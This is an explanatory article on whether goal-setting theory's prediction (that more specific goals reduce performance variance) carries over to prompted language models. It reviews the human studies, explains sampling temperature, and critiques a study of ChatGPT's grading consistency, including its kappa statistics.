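# Goal-setting theory and prompted language models: does a more specific goal reduce variance?

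## Goal-setting theory and how a language model answers a prompt

Goal-setting theory is a psychological theory of how goals affect the way people work. Edwin Locke set out an early version in 1968 and developed it over the following decades with Gary Latham, who tested it in workplaces. Its best-known claim is that people perform better when they pursue demanding, specific goals than when they pursue easy or vague ones. A less familiar prediction is that performance will vary less under a more specific goal, because such a goal leaves less room for interpretation.

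That second prediction matters to users of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A teacher who uses a model to mark essays needs it to give identical essays the same mark, and may hope that more exact instructions will help. Whether the theory supports that hope depends on how a goal affects a person and how a prompt affects a model.

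### Goals and performance in people

*A Meta-Analytic Study of the Effects of Goal Setting on Task Performance* (Mento, Steel and Karren, 1987) traces the idea to two sources in the early twentieth century. Academic psychologists in Würzburg were studying how tasks and intentions shape thought, while the engineer Frederick Taylor was advising factories to give each worker a specific assignment every day. Locke and Latham define a goal broadly as "the object or aim of an action", but their definition presupposes someone who wants the aim. *Goal Setting in Exercise and Physical Activity* (Swann, Buchan and colleagues, 2026) describes goals as mental representations of a desirable end state, and adds that a person must not only intend to reach the outcome but also be willing to put thought, feeling and action into it.

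Goals differ in specificity and in difficulty. Goal specificity is how narrowly a goal defines what counts as achieving it. For a test of reaction speed, *Investigating the role of attentional effort in the efficacy of goal-setting* contrasts the vague goal "do your best" with the specific goal of responding in under 0.4 seconds while keeping accuracy above 95%. Goal difficulty is how high a level of performance the goal requires, whether or not anyone states that level precisely. A goal can have one without the other. For example, "respond within ten seconds" is specific but very easy, while "be faster than you have ever been" is hard but rather loose.

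Measuring how a goal affects the consistency of results requires a measure of their spread. Suppose five people receive the same goal and solve 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 problems. Their mean is 7, and their differences from it are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The squares of those differences are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. The variance is the average of the squares, 10/5 = 2, and the standard deviation is its square root, about 1.41 problems. (Researchers who use a sample to estimate the variance of a larger population divide by one less than the number of observations, which here gives 2.5.) Five people who solved 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8 problems would have the same mean but a variance of only 0.4.

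Most goal-setting research reports its results as an effect size called d, which expresses the difference between two group means in standard deviations:

d = (mean with the goal − mean in the comparison group) / standard deviation

If one group averages 7 problems and the other 6.3, and the standard deviation is 1.41, then d is about 0.5. If the scores are bell-shaped, the average member of the better group would outperform about 69% of the other group. By the psychologist Jacob Cohen's widely used convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

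The theory's two core findings are that hard goals produce better performance than easy goals, and that specific hard goals produce better performance than do-your-best goals, which call for high performance without setting a level. In *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation* (2002), Locke and Latham report effect sizes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. These range from .52 to .82 for difficulty and from .42 to .80 for specific hard goals against do-your-best goals. In one of the larger analyses of the period, Mento and colleagues found d = .58 for difficulty across 70 studies with 7,407 participants. Across 49 studies with 5,844 participants, they found d = .44 for specific hard goals compared with do-your-best instructions, general goals or no goal. This second effect was larger in laboratories (.57) than in workplaces and other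 field settings (.35). They translated the two overall figures into productivity gains of 11.6% and 8.9%, treating one standard deviation as a fifth of average output.

*Unique Effects of Goal Setting on Behavior Change* (Epton, Currie and Armitage, 2017) found a smaller average effect than earlier work, d = .34, across 384 comparisons with 16,523 participants. It pooled only randomised trials in which the goal was the sole difference between the groups, and it included unpublished theses. Its average is probably the safer estimate of what adding a goal does, although it mixes goals of every difficulty. The average also counts some non-significant results as exactly zero where the original papers gave too little data, and leaving those out raises it to .40. Even with this stricter method, difficult goals had a larger effect (.45) than moderate or easy ones (.25 each).

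The evidence for specificity is less clear. A specific hard goal differs from a do-your-best goal in both specificity and difficulty, which is why Mento and colleagues label the comparison "goal specificity/difficulty". Any advantage for the specific hard goal could come from either property or from the combination. *The performance and psychological effects of goal setting in sport* (2022), a meta-analysis of 27 studies, found no statistically significant difference between the effects of specific goals (.37) and non-specific goals (.72). Swann and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which goals did not have to be specific to increase physical activity.

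These effect sizes measure how far the average score moved, in units of the spread, so they don't directly measure consistency. A goal could raise everyone's score by the same amount without changing the variance, or it could reduce the variance without changing the mean.

Locke and Latham explain the effect on performance by four mechanisms:

- **Direction:** a goal turns attention and effort towards activities that serve it and away from those that do not.
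- **Effort:** a harder goal leads people to work with greater intensity.
- **Persistence:** a goal keeps people working for longer.
- **Strategy:** a goal leads people to use, or to look for, better ways of doing the task.

In the theory, a goal's effect also depends on several conditions. People must be committed to the goal, meaning determined to reach it and unwilling to lower or abandon it. They must also have the ability to do what it demands and get feedback on their progress. Goals have stronger effects on simple tasks than on complex ones, which require more separate acts and decisions. In more recent versions of the theory, people also need adequate resources, and beginners at a complex task should aim to learn how to do it before they aim for a particular result.

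The evidence for the conditions is more mixed than for the core findings. Mento and colleagues found that feedback made a large difference (d = .87) in three studies that compared specific hard goals with and without it, but those studies had only 170 participants in total. Epton and colleagues found almost no effect (d = .01) in 25 comparisons of goals plus feedback with a control condition. Interventions that added an explicit commitment to the goal had a smaller effect (.20) than goal setting alone (.34). Epton and colleagues suggest that the small number of studies may explain why these additions helped so little. They had only one case in which researchers manipulated commitment to a hard goal, which is where the theory expects commitment to matter most.

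### From prompt to answer in a language model

A prompt may contain a question, an essay to mark, a list of criteria, or a sentence such as "aim for the highest possible accuracy", and the model receives all of it as text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model uses these tokens to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores determine how likely each one is to come next. The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. These steps repeat with the longer text until the answer is complete.

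The conversion from scores to probabilities uses a formula called the softmax. If z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on are the scores of the possible tokens, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where exp is the exponential function, the sum in the denominator runs over all tokens, and T is a setting called the temperature. Dividing by a small T stretches the differences between the scores, so the leading token takes most of the probability. A large T shrinks the differences and makes the less likely tokens more common. As T approaches zero, the procedure amounts to picking the top token every time.

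Take a model that has to mark an essay out of ten, and suppose that only three marks have any real chance, with scores of 2, 1 and 0:

| Mark | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| 8 | 1 | 12% | 24% | 31% |
| 6 | 0 | 2% | 9% | 19% |

With the same essay and instructions, the variance of the mark over many repetitions would be about 0.12 at the lowest of these temperatures, 0.31 at the middle one and 0.48 at the highest. An early draw can also affect later text. If the model gives the mark before the reasons, a draw of 8 will usually lead to a paragraph defending an 8.

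The model computes the scores from the prompt, and temperature then only rescales them. If a more specific instruction raised the score of "7" from 2 to 4 in the example, the variance at a temperature of 1 would fall from 0.31 to about 0.06. If the added detail instead gave "7" and "8" a score of 2 each, the variance would rise to about 0.37. Whether extra detail concentrates the probabilities depends on how the particular model responds to the particular wording.

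Wording matters even more when users cannot set the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, requests that set the temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026. An entry from November still describes requests that set it on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so support for the setting differs even among one company's models.

A language model trained only to predict the next token won't necessarily do what a prompt asks. It might follow "Mark this essay out of ten" with another exam instruction, because such instructions often appear together. Developers therefore train the model further on example requests with suitable responses, which is called instruction tuning, and then usually on judgements of which responses are better. After this, the likely continuation of a request is an attempt to fulfil it. Anthropic trains its models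 on alternating user and assistant turns, so that the model produces the assistant's next message. Because of this further training, a goal in a prompt, such as "be consistent", shifts the probabilities towards the sort of text the model has learned to produce after such words.

A run is one fresh generation from a given prompt, with no memory of earlier generations. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the Messages API, through which other software sends text to Claude, is stateless, so a program must send the whole conversation again with each request. A recent trial feature avoids this by keeping the conversation on the company's servers until five minutes after the last request. The guide also notes that the assistant's earlier turns need not have come from the model. A programmer can insert a turn in which the assistant promises to mark strictly, and get an answer that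 follows on from a promise the model never made.

### What the comparison has to settle

Suppose a model marks one essay in five runs from an identical prompt and gives it 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the same numbers as in the earlier example. The run-to-run variance is again 2. Among people, a variance of 2 could be between-person variance, from five workers who each did a task once, or within-person variance, from one worker who did it five times. Run-to-run variance looks more like within-person variance, because a single model produces every result. But a worker on the fifth attempt remembers the other four and may be bored or better practised, while the model's fifth run starts from the prompt exactly as the first did.

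Goal-setting theory describes people who accept a goal, keep it over time, compare their progress with it, and work harder when they fall short. A language model has a goal only as text in its context, the text from which it computes its next token, and a new run includes the goal only if someone supplies it again. The theory attributes lower variance to a specific goal leaving less room for interpretation. This explanation could still apply to a model, since it seems to require only instructions that exclude some readings. It is less clear what effort, persistence and commitment would correspond to in a model. A more specific prompt might therefore make a model more consistent even if most of the psychology behind the theory has no counterpart in the model. That result would support the theory's prediction without showing that the model pursues goals as people do.

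## What the variance prediction says and how it was tested on people

### The reasoning behind the prediction

According to goal-setting theory, a harder goal raises average performance, while a more specific goal makes people's performances more alike, whether the average is high or low. If everyone in a class has the goal of solving exactly three problems, most should solve three, even if they could all solve ten.

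Locke, Chah and colleagues (1989), in *Separating the effects of goal specificity from goal level*, attributed the greater variation in performance under vague goals to differences in how people interpret them. They wrote, "Vague goals can be interpreted in many different ways by different people." One person may take "get a high score" to mean 1,300 points, while another takes it to mean 1,700. They will then aim for different scores and probably reach different ones. The goal "score 1,500" gives both people the same target.

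A simple model shows which part of the variation this argument covers. Suppose that person i reads the goal as a target gᵢ and usually lands above or below it by an amount aᵢ, which depends on ability. On any one trial t, the score also differs from the person's usual level by eᵢₜ, because of luck, tiredness or inattention. The score is then

xᵢₜ = gᵢ + aᵢ + eᵢₜ

and, if the three parts vary independently of one another,

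variance of all scores = Var(g) + Var(a) + Var(e)

Var(g) and Var(a) together make up the between-person variance, and Var(e) is the within-person variance. A goal that everyone accepts and reads in the same way reduces Var(g) to zero. It does not directly change differences in ability, Var(a), or the variation within one person, Var(e).

How much a specific goal reduces variance depends on how much control people have over their performance. Three people told to write "a long answer" might aim for 300, 500 and 700 words, which is a standard deviation of 163 words. If the instruction is "write 500 words", nearly all of that spread should disappear, because anyone can count words and stop. "Score eight free throws out of ten" also gives basketball players a common target, but a good player and a beginner will still get very different results. Locke and Latham wrote in their 2002 review that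 specificity reduces variation "insofar as performance is fully controllable".

Locke and colleagues also thought that specificity would affect what a person does during the task. Someone with a vague goal can lower their standard partway through and still claim to be doing their best, but someone with a numerical goal who does the same will clearly fall short of it. If that is right, g can drift from trial to trial under a vague goal, and a specific goal should also reduce within-person variance.

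There is some direct evidence that people differ in how they interpret vague goals. In *Explaining Performance Variability*, Jackson and Zedeck (1982) had 263 students build Lego vehicles and work out how much carpet to buy for a set of rooms, then asked them whether the experimenter had set them a goal. Of the students given a numerical goal, 95% said yes, and nine in ten of those could state it correctly. Only 42% of the students told to do their best said yes. However, Jackson and Zedeck compared average performance, so their results don't show that these differences in understanding made the scores more spread out.

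### Two experiments from 1989

A test of the prediction has to vary specificity while holding difficulty constant, which researchers have found hard to do. Schmidt (2008), in *Learning and Performance Goals*, calls the usual do-your-best comparison a "straw man", because such a goal sets no standard to reach. Schmidt tried to separate a goal's specificity from whether it concerned learning or scoring, but the experiment failed to do so, and extensive further analysis did not reveal why. Xu (2014), in *Motivational Differences in Aiming for Wide or Narrow Goals*, says the evidence is mixed on whether specificity has its own effect on the level of performance.

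Locke and colleagues combined three levels of goal specificity with three levels of difficulty, giving nine conditions. Kuljanin (2008) describes their two experiments in detail and criticises both in a master's thesis at Michigan State University, *Disentangling the Effects of Goal Difficulty and Specificity*.

In the reaction-time experiment, people pressed a key when they saw a light. One group had vague goals. Each person in it was asked to respond as fast as possible, moderately fast, and slowly, in varying order. The researchers then used this group's times to set goals for two other groups. One received ranges of times that did not overlap, and the other received exact times. The moderate and slow targets were the midpoints of those ranges, but the fast target was a time that only the quickest tenth of the vague group had achieved. Each condition had 16 people, which implies 48 in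 all.

Kuljanin reports that more specific goals reduced between-person variance in reaction times, while slower goals increased it. Slower goals also increased within-person variance, the variation in each person's times from trial to trial, but this variance was about the same under vague and exact goals.

The model above predicts this if each person settles on one reading of the goal at the start and sticks to it. The exact target removes Var(g) and leaves Var(e) unchanged. The result is evidence against the idea that people with vague goals keep redefining them as they go, although with 16 people per condition the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect.

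The distinction matters for language models because their run-to-run variance is closer to the within-person kind. If the 1989 result carried over directly, a more specific prompt would bring different models closer to one another without making any single model more consistent from run to run. But the comparison may fail if a model settles on a different reading of an instruction in each run, while a person keeps one reading from trial to trial. Some of the model's run-to-run variance would then come from interpretation, and a more specific prompt could reduce that part.

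In the other experiment, people listed improvements to their university's business programme, with different people in each of the nine conditions. The vague hard goal was to list a large number of improvements, and the specific goals were to list "exactly" two, three or four. Variation again fell as the goals became more specific. The researchers had set the specific hard goal at the average number listed by the vague hard group, and the two groups' averages did not differ significantly. This fits the claim that specificity without extra difficulty does not raise performance.

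Listing ideas is close to the fully controllable task that the theory describes, since anyone who can think of four improvements can stop at four. That also makes the test easy to pass. The word "exactly" rules out going over the target, so participants can remove nearly all the spread just by following the instruction. Locke and colleagues acknowledged that the task may have limited how much performance could vary.

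Kuljanin's main objection to the reaction-time experiment is that its slow goals may have been the hard ones. Someone with a very fast target only has to react as quickly as possible, while someone who has to press the key at exactly half a second must judge the interval and can press too early or too late. The larger spread under slow goals could therefore come from trouble with timing, which would also explain why the spread was larger both between people and within each person.

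This objection makes it unclear what "difficulty" meant in the experiment, but it affects the finding on specificity less. At any given speed, the vague and exact groups faced much the same timing problem, and the exact group still varied less from person to person. The objection does weaken the within-person result, because if most of the variation from trial to trial came from timing errors, any variation caused by a person's changing interpretation of the goal would have been hard to detect.

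Kuljanin also criticises how the wider literature handles feedback. Many experimenters withheld scores from people with vague goals, or gave them scores from work periods of different lengths, to stop them from inventing numerical goals. A person who can see their scores may turn "do your best" into "beat my last score", and if a whole group did this, it might become more consistent with no change in the instructions. This objection applies less to the 1989 experiments. Locke and colleagues found that giving feedback to people with vague hard goals did not alter their results, and in the listing task everyone could count their own ideas.

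### A radar simulation with vague and exact targets

Kuljanin then ran a much larger experiment in which everyone got feedback. Psychology students monitored 22 objects on a simulated radar screen and made a series of decisions about each one. They gained 100 points for a correct decision and lost 100 for a wrong one. There were ten trials of four minutes, and the students saw their results after each. They had one of four goals:

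| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | "get a low score" | "get a high score" |
| Specific | "get a score of 800 points" | "get a score of 1700 points" |

In a pilot study, 800 points was the 10th percentile of performance and 1,700 was the 90th. Half of the students in each group also saw a table showing how earlier players had scored, which made eight conditions. The analysis covered 480 of the 526 students who took part.

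Kuljanin used the same method as Locke and colleagues, averaging each student's scores over trials 5 to 10, randomly dividing each condition into four subgroups, and calculating the variance within each subgroup. This gave 32 variances, 16 from specific goals and 16 from vague ones. Taking logarithms keeps a few very large variances from dominating the comparison. The mean log variance was 4.98 with specific goals and 5.30 with vague goals.

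The thesis does not give the base of the logarithms, but the scores imply base 10. In that base, the two figures correspond to standard deviations of about 309 and 447 points, which is plausible for students who typically scored between several hundred and 2,000. Natural logarithms would give only about 12 and 14 points. The difference of 0.32 therefore means that the variance was about 2.1 times (10^0.32) as large under vague goals as under specific goals.

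Kuljanin reports this difference as F(1,30) = 9.11, p < .001. F compares the gap between the two sets of log variances with the spread within each set, and p is the probability of a gap at least this large if specificity made no difference. The reported p is too small, because an F of 9.11 with these sample sizes gives a p of about .005. That is still fairly strong evidence, but the size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3.4 times as much variance under vague goals as under specific ones.

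A second test in the thesis has a much larger F, 93.45, but adds little because it combined students with easy and hard goals before comparing their spread. Students who were trying to get a low score finished hundreds of points below those who were trying to get a high one, so the combined vague group was bound to look more varied. The standard errors reported with the test, 32.88 for specific goals and 34.14 for vague ones, do not show a difference in spread either. Multiplying each standard error by the square root of its group size (249 students with specific goals and 231 with vague goals) gives a standard deviation of about 519 points for both groups.

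The more important qualification is that the halving came from the easy goals. Follow-up analyses showed that specificity sharply reduced the variance for those goals but didn't reduce it for hard ones. If the difference for hard goals was really zero, students with the vague easy goal must have had more than four times the variance of those with the specific easy goal.

The instruction "get a low score" is unusually open. When Kuljanin began collecting data, some students took it to mean that they should drive their scores far below zero. Later students were told that negative scores would not count, and the analysis excluded anyone who still scored −300 or less in one of the later trials. Even so, students could reasonably disagree about what counted as low. Students told to "get a high score" had much less to decide, because a higher score was always better and only their ability limited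 it. Adding the figure of 1,700 gave them little useful information.

The scores under the specific easy goal also don't fit the theory's explanation, even though the experiment confirmed its prediction on average. Students with a target of 800 points averaged about 1,600. They seem to have treated 800 as a minimum and carried on, so the shared target cannot explain why their scores were similar. More likely, most of them were playing close to the limit of their ability, as the students with hard goals were. Kuljanin suggests repeating the experiment with the instruction to get "exactly" 800 points, which is closer to the wording Locke and colleagues used in their listing task.

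Kuljanin offers a different explanation for the large spread under the vague easy goal. Students who saw the table of earlier scores averaged around 800 points, while those who did not averaged around 600, so they may have picked different reference points. This difference can explain little of the spread, because the analysis measured the variance separately for students with and without the table. Even if it had not, combining two equal groups whose averages differ by 200 points would have added only 10,000 to the variance, which was typically about 200,000 under vague goals.

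The one other direct test is Wright and Kacmar's (1994) *Goal Specificity as a Determinant of Goal Commitment and Goal Change*, which used similar phrases for its vague goals. According to Kuljanin, it also found that performance varied more under vague goals than under specific ones. People with specific goals also made smaller changes to the goals they set for themselves, which gives some support to the idea that a vague standard is easier to revise along the way.

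### Variation within one person

More recent studies of attention give a better view of within-person variance because they record many responses from each person. Strayer, Robison and Unsworth (2023), in *Effects of goal-setting on sustained attention and attention lapses*, gave 108 students a test with 200 trials. On each trial, a cross appeared in one of four boxes, and the student pressed the matching key. Half had the goal of responding as quickly and accurately as possible. The others had to keep their reaction times under 0.4 seconds while staying as accurate as possible. Both groups saw their reaction time after every correct response.

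The researchers sorted each student's response times from fastest to slowest and divided them into five equal parts. Overall, the two groups did not differ reliably in speed (p = .113). But the effect of the goal varied across the fifths (p = .009) and was largest in the slowest one. Students with the specific goal had fewer very slow responses, or less extreme ones, so each student's times were less spread out at the slow end.

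This makes it harder to rely on the earlier finding that specificity leaves within-person variance unchanged. The newer experiment had 54 people per group instead of 16, and it measured the part of the distribution where lapses of attention show up. The evidence is still not very strong. When Strayer and colleagues counted responses that took more than twice a student's own average, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = .092). They also describe earlier experiments on a simpler reaction test. A specific goal shortened the slow end of the distribution twice, but did not in a later experiment with a range of goal levels.

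Their explanation is that students with a specific goal may have put more effort into paying attention and so drifted off less often, which has little to do with interpretation. In the model's terms, the goal would be reducing Var(e) directly. A language model would get the same benefit only if some of its run-to-run variance came from something like a lapse of attention that a goal could prevent.

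*Investigating the role of attentional effort in the efficacy of goal-setting* reported larger effects in an experiment with 80 participants and almost the same task. One group had to respond as quickly as possible. The other had a target that fell from 450 to 400 to 350 milliseconds over the three parts of the test. Both groups had to keep their accuracy above 95%.

| | Vague speed goal | Specific speed goals |
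|---|---|---|
| Average reaction time | 492 ms | 414 ms |
| Standard deviation between people | 87.8 ms | 45.1 ms |
| Average of each person's fastest fifth | 375 ms | 330 ms |
| Average of each person's slowest fifth | 658 ms | 528 ms |
| Average accuracy | 98.0% | 95.9% |
| Standard deviation of accuracy between people | 0.9 points | 2.1 points |

The between-person variance in speed was almost three-quarters lower with the specific goals. The gap between a person's fastest and slowest responses was also smaller, at 199 milliseconds instead of 283. Part of these reductions could reflect the higher speed, since shorter times have less room to vary. But the standard deviation between people also fell as a share of the average, from about 18% to 11%.

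The experiment cannot show that specificity was responsible, because the specific goals also became harder as the test went on. Response speed has a physical limit, so people's response times will tend to become more alike as harder goals push them toward it. The radar experiment has a similar problem, since the students with the most consistent scores also seem to have been playing close to their best.

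The specific speed targets went with more uniform speed but less uniform accuracy. Although both groups had the same accuracy goal, the group with specific speed targets made more errors, and the number of errors varied more among its members. Some of that extra spread is chance, because error counts naturally vary more when errors are more common. Over 180 trials, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.0 percentage point at 98.0% accuracy and 1.5 points at 95.9%, so it does not explain all of the increase to 2.1. The paper suggests that students with a speed target may have treated 95% accuracy as good enough and accepted more errors to go faster.

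## A direct test: ChatGPT grading the same work with four prompts

The variance prediction is easier to test on a language model than on people, because one model can do the same task many times from an identical prompt. Kumar (2025), in *The Limits of Goal-Setting Theory in LLM-Driven Assessment*, tested it on ChatGPT and concluded that more specific prompts did not make its grading more consistent. The experiment is relevant to the prediction, but Kumar measured variance with the wrong number, and the data support a weaker conclusion than the published one.

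### The experiment and its results

Kumar starts with two ways users may think about a chatbot. In "Model M", it is a machine and a prompt works like a program. In "Model H", it resembles a human colleague and a prompt gives it a goal. Kumar expects people who know their own field well but know little about AI to hold Model H. They would expect detailed instructions to make the chatbot more consistent, as goal-setting theory predicts for people.

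A negative result would count against Model H, but a positive result would not favour it over Model M, because a more complete program also produces less random variation.

The graded work came from a course on software systems that Kumar taught at a software company. After a demonstration of the product Zoho Expense, participants described its components, how each component behaves, how they interact and how the system behaves as a whole. ChatGPT scored 29 of these submissions from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) on each of the four parts. Kumar analysed only the scores for the last part, reasoning that it draws on the other three.

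All four prompts contained the question and basic details of the expected solution. They differed in whether they also included a model solution and a rubric, which is a list of criteria and score levels. Kumar wrote the model solution, and an OpenAI model wrote the rubric. Kumar ran each prompt six times and calculated Cohen's kappa for each of the prompt's 15 pairs of runs. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two sets of ratings, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

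| Prompt | Mean of 15 kappas | Standard deviation of the kappas |
|---|---|---|
| Neither aid | .822 | .068 |
| Model solution only | .748 | .056 |
| Rubric only | .825 | .068 |
| Rubric and model solution | .765 | .073 |

Kumar calls the mean kappa ChatGPT's "performance" and the standard deviation of the kappas its "performance variance", and tests each separately. The mean kappas differed significantly among the four prompts in an analysis of variance (F(3,56) = 5.24, p = .0029). In Tukey's pairwise comparisons, agreement was lower with the model solution alone than with neither aid (p = .018) or with the rubric alone (p = .013), and no other pair differed significantly. The four standard deviations did not differ significantly in Levene's test, which compares spreads (F(3,56) = 0.498, p = .685).

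Kumar concludes from this that extra detail neither reliably improved ChatGPT's performance nor reduced its variance, and that Model H may not apply to such systems. Kumar also argues that ChatGPT can perform worse when it has more relevant information, and attributes this to a structural weakness in how it combines several kinds of guidance.

### Agreement between runs already measures variance

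The results in this experiment are ChatGPT's scores. If six runs give a submission nearly the same score, run-to-run variance is low and kappa is usually high. So the test that Kumar presents as a test of performance is the one relevant to the variance prediction.

The standard deviation of the kappas measures how much agreement varies between pairs of runs, not how well the runs agree overall. Suppose that six runs disagreed so badly that every pair had a kappa of .30. The standard deviation would be zero, and by Kumar's definition the grader would be perfectly stable. Now suppose that five runs were identical and the sixth had a kappa of .70 with each of them. The mean would be .90, but the standard deviation would rise to about .15. A teacher would still prefer this grader to the first, because its runs agree more closely. The Levene result is therefore not evidence for or against the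 theory.

That leaves the mean kappas. Adding a rubric to the barest prompt left the mean almost unchanged (.822 to .825), and adding a model solution lowered it. On a first reading, then, the prediction still fails, though for a different reason from the one Kumar gives. How badly it fails depends on what else can change a kappa and on how much information 60 kappas contain.

### What kappa does with bunched scores

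Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement that chance alone would produce, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₑ comes from multiplying the shares of items that the two raters put in each category, then adding up the products over all the categories. Its value depends on how the scores are distributed. The table shows two pairs of runs, each grading 100 essays as pass or fail.

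| | Half the essays pass | Nine in ten pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both runs pass the essay | 45 | 85 |
| Both runs fail it | 45 | 5 |
| The runs disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | .80 | .44 |

The runs contradict each other on ten essays in both cases, yet kappa falls by almost half. Kappa corrects for chance agreement with good reason. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give the example of a label that applies 95% of the time. Two raters who used it at that rate without reading anything would agree on about 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be no better than chance. But the correction also means that kappa can change when the mix of scores changes, even if the runs disagree just as often.

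Kumar used a weighted version of kappa, which treats a disagreement between 2 and 5 as three times as serious as one between 2 and 3. With these linear weights the formula reduces to

κ = 1 − (average gap between the two runs' scores) / (average gap expected by chance)

The chance gap is the average difference between a randomly chosen score from one run and a randomly chosen score from the other. If it was 1.2 points under the barest prompt, a kappa of .822 means that the two runs typically differed by 0.21 points on the same submission. If the model solution led ChatGPT to use a narrower range of scores, so that the chance gap fell to 0.85 points, the same 0.21-point difference would give a kappa of about .75. That would account for the whole drop without any loss of consistency. A narrower range is plausible, since most submissions may look equally incomplete next to an ideal answer, but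 Kumar does not report the distribution of scores, so this can't be checked.

Bunching had the same effect in another grading study. In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025) had five models mark 67 Italian psychology essays three times each. They measured repeatability with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and compares how each repetition ranks the essays. No model's W exceeded .42. On pertinence, which was marked out of 6, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 all averaged 6.00 and had a W of 0.00. They gave almost every essay full marks every time, so the marks were highly consistent but left no ranking for the next repetition to reproduce. This probably explains why the paper describes the models as both highly consistent and weakly reliable across repetitions.

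### Sixty kappas from 24 runs

The analysis of variance treats the 60 kappas as independent observations, but they come from only 24 runs, and each run takes part in five pairs. If ChatGPT graded unusually in one run, all five of that run's kappas would fall.

Let σ² be the variance of a single kappa over repeated experiments and ρ the correlation between two kappas that share a run. Each pair shares a run with eight others, so the variance of the mean for one prompt is

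Var(mean κ) = σ²(1 + 8ρ) / 15

The usual test assumes that ρ is zero. If ρ were .5, its largest possible value, the 15 kappas would carry no more information than three independent ones. Correlation also makes the kappas for one prompt more alike than independent kappas would be, which shrinks the scatter that the test uses for comparison. Together, the two effects inflate F by a factor of roughly (1 + 8ρ) / (1 − 4ρ/7).

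A correlation of only .1 would lower F from 5.24 to about 2.7, where p is slightly above .05. At .25, F would be about 1.5, which is far from significant. The true correlation is unknown without the individual kappas, but it could easily exceed .1 because a single unusual run affects so many pairs. The reported p of .0029 is therefore much too low.

The four prompts cover every combination of including or omitting a rubric and a model solution, which allows a more informative comparison than the one Kumar made. The average kappa was .795 for the two prompts with a rubric and .785 for the two without. It was .757 for the two prompts with a model solution and .824 for the two without. Almost all the variation in kappa among the prompts is therefore associated with whether they included a model solution.

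That drop of .067 is suggestive. It would be 3.9 standard errors if the kappas were independent, but only about 2.1 if ρ were .25 and 1.5 if ρ were .5. The rubric's gain of .010 is far too small to distinguish from zero, but the experiment could have missed a useful improvement. If ρ were .25, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −.06 to +.08, and a gain of .08 would remove more than a third of the disagreement that remained without a rubric.

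### Were the prompts more specific?

A prompt with more instructions and data does not necessarily set a more specific goal in the theory's sense, though Kumar equates the two. A rubric makes the goal more specific because it describes the work that earns a 3 and the work that earns a 4. A model solution shows what a 5 looks like, but not how much to deduct for a missing component or whether to deduct anything for a valid description that takes a different approach. It may even add ambiguity about how closely a submission should resemble the example.

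The prompts therefore can't be ranked in a single order from least to most specific. The prompt with both aids contains more than either prompt with one, but there is no clear basis for ranking the rubric above or below the model solution. The two aids may also push the scores in different directions, as separate instructions in a long prompt sometimes do. Finding that a model solution makes grading less consistent would be useful, but it would be weak evidence about the effect of a more precise goal.

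Even the barest prompt was more specific than "do your best", since it fixed a five-point scale, named the four parts to score and gave basic details of the expected solution. Agreement was already high with this prompt, perhaps also because a trained model tends to interpret a loose request in one usual way, so the rubric had limited room to improve it. Another OpenAI model wrote the rubric, so its standards may have been close to those ChatGPT would have applied anyway.

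The hard goals in Kuljanin's radar simulation had a similar weakness, since an exact figure added little to "get a high score". A rubric that repeats the grader's existing standards should add just as little.

The test also covers only one chatbot, one task and one of the four scored parts. Kumar identifies the grader only as ChatGPT. The paper names two OpenAI models, but for other purposes. GPT-4o helped with the writing, and a model listed as "GPT-4 (o3)" produced the rubric. The paper doesn't give the grader's temperature, so readers can't tell how much of the disagreement came from random sampling. It also doesn't give the model version, so ChatGPT may have run on different models for different prompts.

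It is also unclear whether ChatGPT graded all 29 submissions in one conversation. If it did, the earlier scores would have stayed in its context, and strict grading early on could have made the later grading strict too. This would be another reason for kappas that share a run to rise and fall together.

### A more direct analysis

The same data would support a simpler test. For each submission, take the six scores from one prompt and calculate their variance. Then average those variances over the 29 submissions:

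V = (1/29) Σₛ [ Σᵣ (xₛᵣ − x̄ₛ)² / 5 ]

Here xₛᵣ is the score of submission s in run r, and x̄ₛ is that submission's average over the six runs. Scores of 3, 3, 3, 4, 3 and 3 have a variance of 0.17, and scores of 2, 4, 3, 5, 3 and 4 have a variance of 1.10. V is the run-to-run variance in squared points, with no correction for chance. The theory predicts that V will be smaller with a rubric than without one.

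A researcher can estimate the uncertainty in the ratio of the two prompts' V by resampling whole runs. For each prompt, the researcher draws six runs at random from the six available, allowing repeats, and recalculates V, then takes the ratio. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the ratios gives an approximate confidence interval. Resampling whole runs keeps each run's scores together, so an odd run counts once instead of five times. When a run is drawn twice, the two copies have identical scores, which lowers V by about a sixth on average. This happens for both prompts, so the effect largely cancels out of the ratio.

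The analysis should report the average score and the spread between submissions alongside V, because a grader that gives every submission a 3 has a V of zero but is useless. These measures would show whether a prompt made the scores more consistent across runs or merely moved all submissions closer to the same score. The analysis could also separate differences in overall strictness between runs from disagreements about particular submissions.

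Six runs are too few for a precise answer, but more runs would cost little. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, spent about $460 to collect 110,571 responses from models grading essays. At that rate, the 696 gradings in Kumar's design would cost about $3.

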